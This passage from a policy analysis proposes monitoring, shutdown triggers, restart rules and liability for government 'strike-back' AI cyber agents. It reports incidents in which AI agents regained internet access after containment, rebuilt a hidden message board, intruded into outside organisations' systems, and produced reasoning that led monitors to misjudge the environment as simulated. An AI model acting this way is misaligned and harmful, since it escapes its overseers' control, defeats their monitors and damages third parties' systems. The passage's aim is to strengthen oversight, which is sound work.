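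Logs should include the agent's written reasoning, but investigators should not treat it as proof of why the agent acted. Anthropic drew its first, mistaken conclusion largely from what the models had written. Written reasoning can also mislead automatic monitors. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. At least one monitor should therefore see only the agent's actions. Anthropic reports that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. OpenAI found that its existing monitors, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

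Monitors help only if someone responds to their alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a model's activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is too slow for strike-back, because an agent that blocks a server for ten minutes at a time could renew the block twice before anyone had to act. The system should pause at once and let people investigate afterwards, since a false alarm would only end a strike early.

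| What triggers shutdown | What stops | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a target or action outside the order | That strike | The official who signed the order |
| The agent's machine contacts the outside without passing the check | Every agent on that network | The head of the agency, once engineers have closed the route |
| The agent acts on a permission that did not come from the official | Every agent that uses the same model | The head of the agency, after new tests |
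| A hosting company reports an unexpected user or more harm than forecast | That strike and any other based on the same target list | The signing official, with a corrected list |
| The log has a gap | That strike | The signing official, once the log works again |
| The supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools | All strikes | The reviewer, after repeating the tests |

The rules for restarting deserve as much attention as the triggers. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after its agents caused an outage, and rebuilt the affected service by 8 July. The agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board the same day. Staff had fixed the service without understanding what the agents had been using it for, even though an internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May. A restart should therefore require a written explanation of the cause as well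 as a repair.

### Who answers for an error

The State that runs the agent is responsible to other States for the agent's errors, under the rules on conduct that exceeds authority. Within the government and its contractors, each organisation can easily assume that another is responsible. Anthropic attributed its open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A person familiar with the tests told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side could expect something different. A strike-back contract should therefore name one person who confirms in writing that the fixed check is the agent's only way out of the system.

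Someone must also be accountable for switching off the model's safeguards. After Meta's incident, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company a letter asking how it authorises reduced safeguards during tests. The question is more pressing for strike-back, where the safeguards against hacking stay off permanently. The official who approves the system should separately sign off on removing them, after seeing how the model behaves without them.

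The company that runs the model may be the only party able to stop it. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, argues in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, that governments should authorise such companies in advance to take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as suspending an agent. Companies would still need government authorisation to enter an adversary's or a third country's systems. He adds that governments need enough technical skill to judge what companies tell them, or their authority "exists only on paper". An agency that cannot read the logs must rely on its contractor to report the contractor's own mistakes.

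Each party can then be responsible for what it controls. The signing official is responsible for the target and the permitted acts, the operator for the check and the response to alarms, and the supplier for software defects and unannounced changes to the model. The contract should include a presumption that the operator was at fault if the log for a strike is missing, because otherwise an operator could benefit from losing the log.

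The owner of a server struck by mistake may never find out who did it. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that its models had entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The operator should therefore have to search its logs for mistaken strikes and inform the owners. In the hospital case, the clinic whose appointments disappeared for an hour should receive the name of the responsible ministry, a description of what the agent did, and an address to send its claim to.
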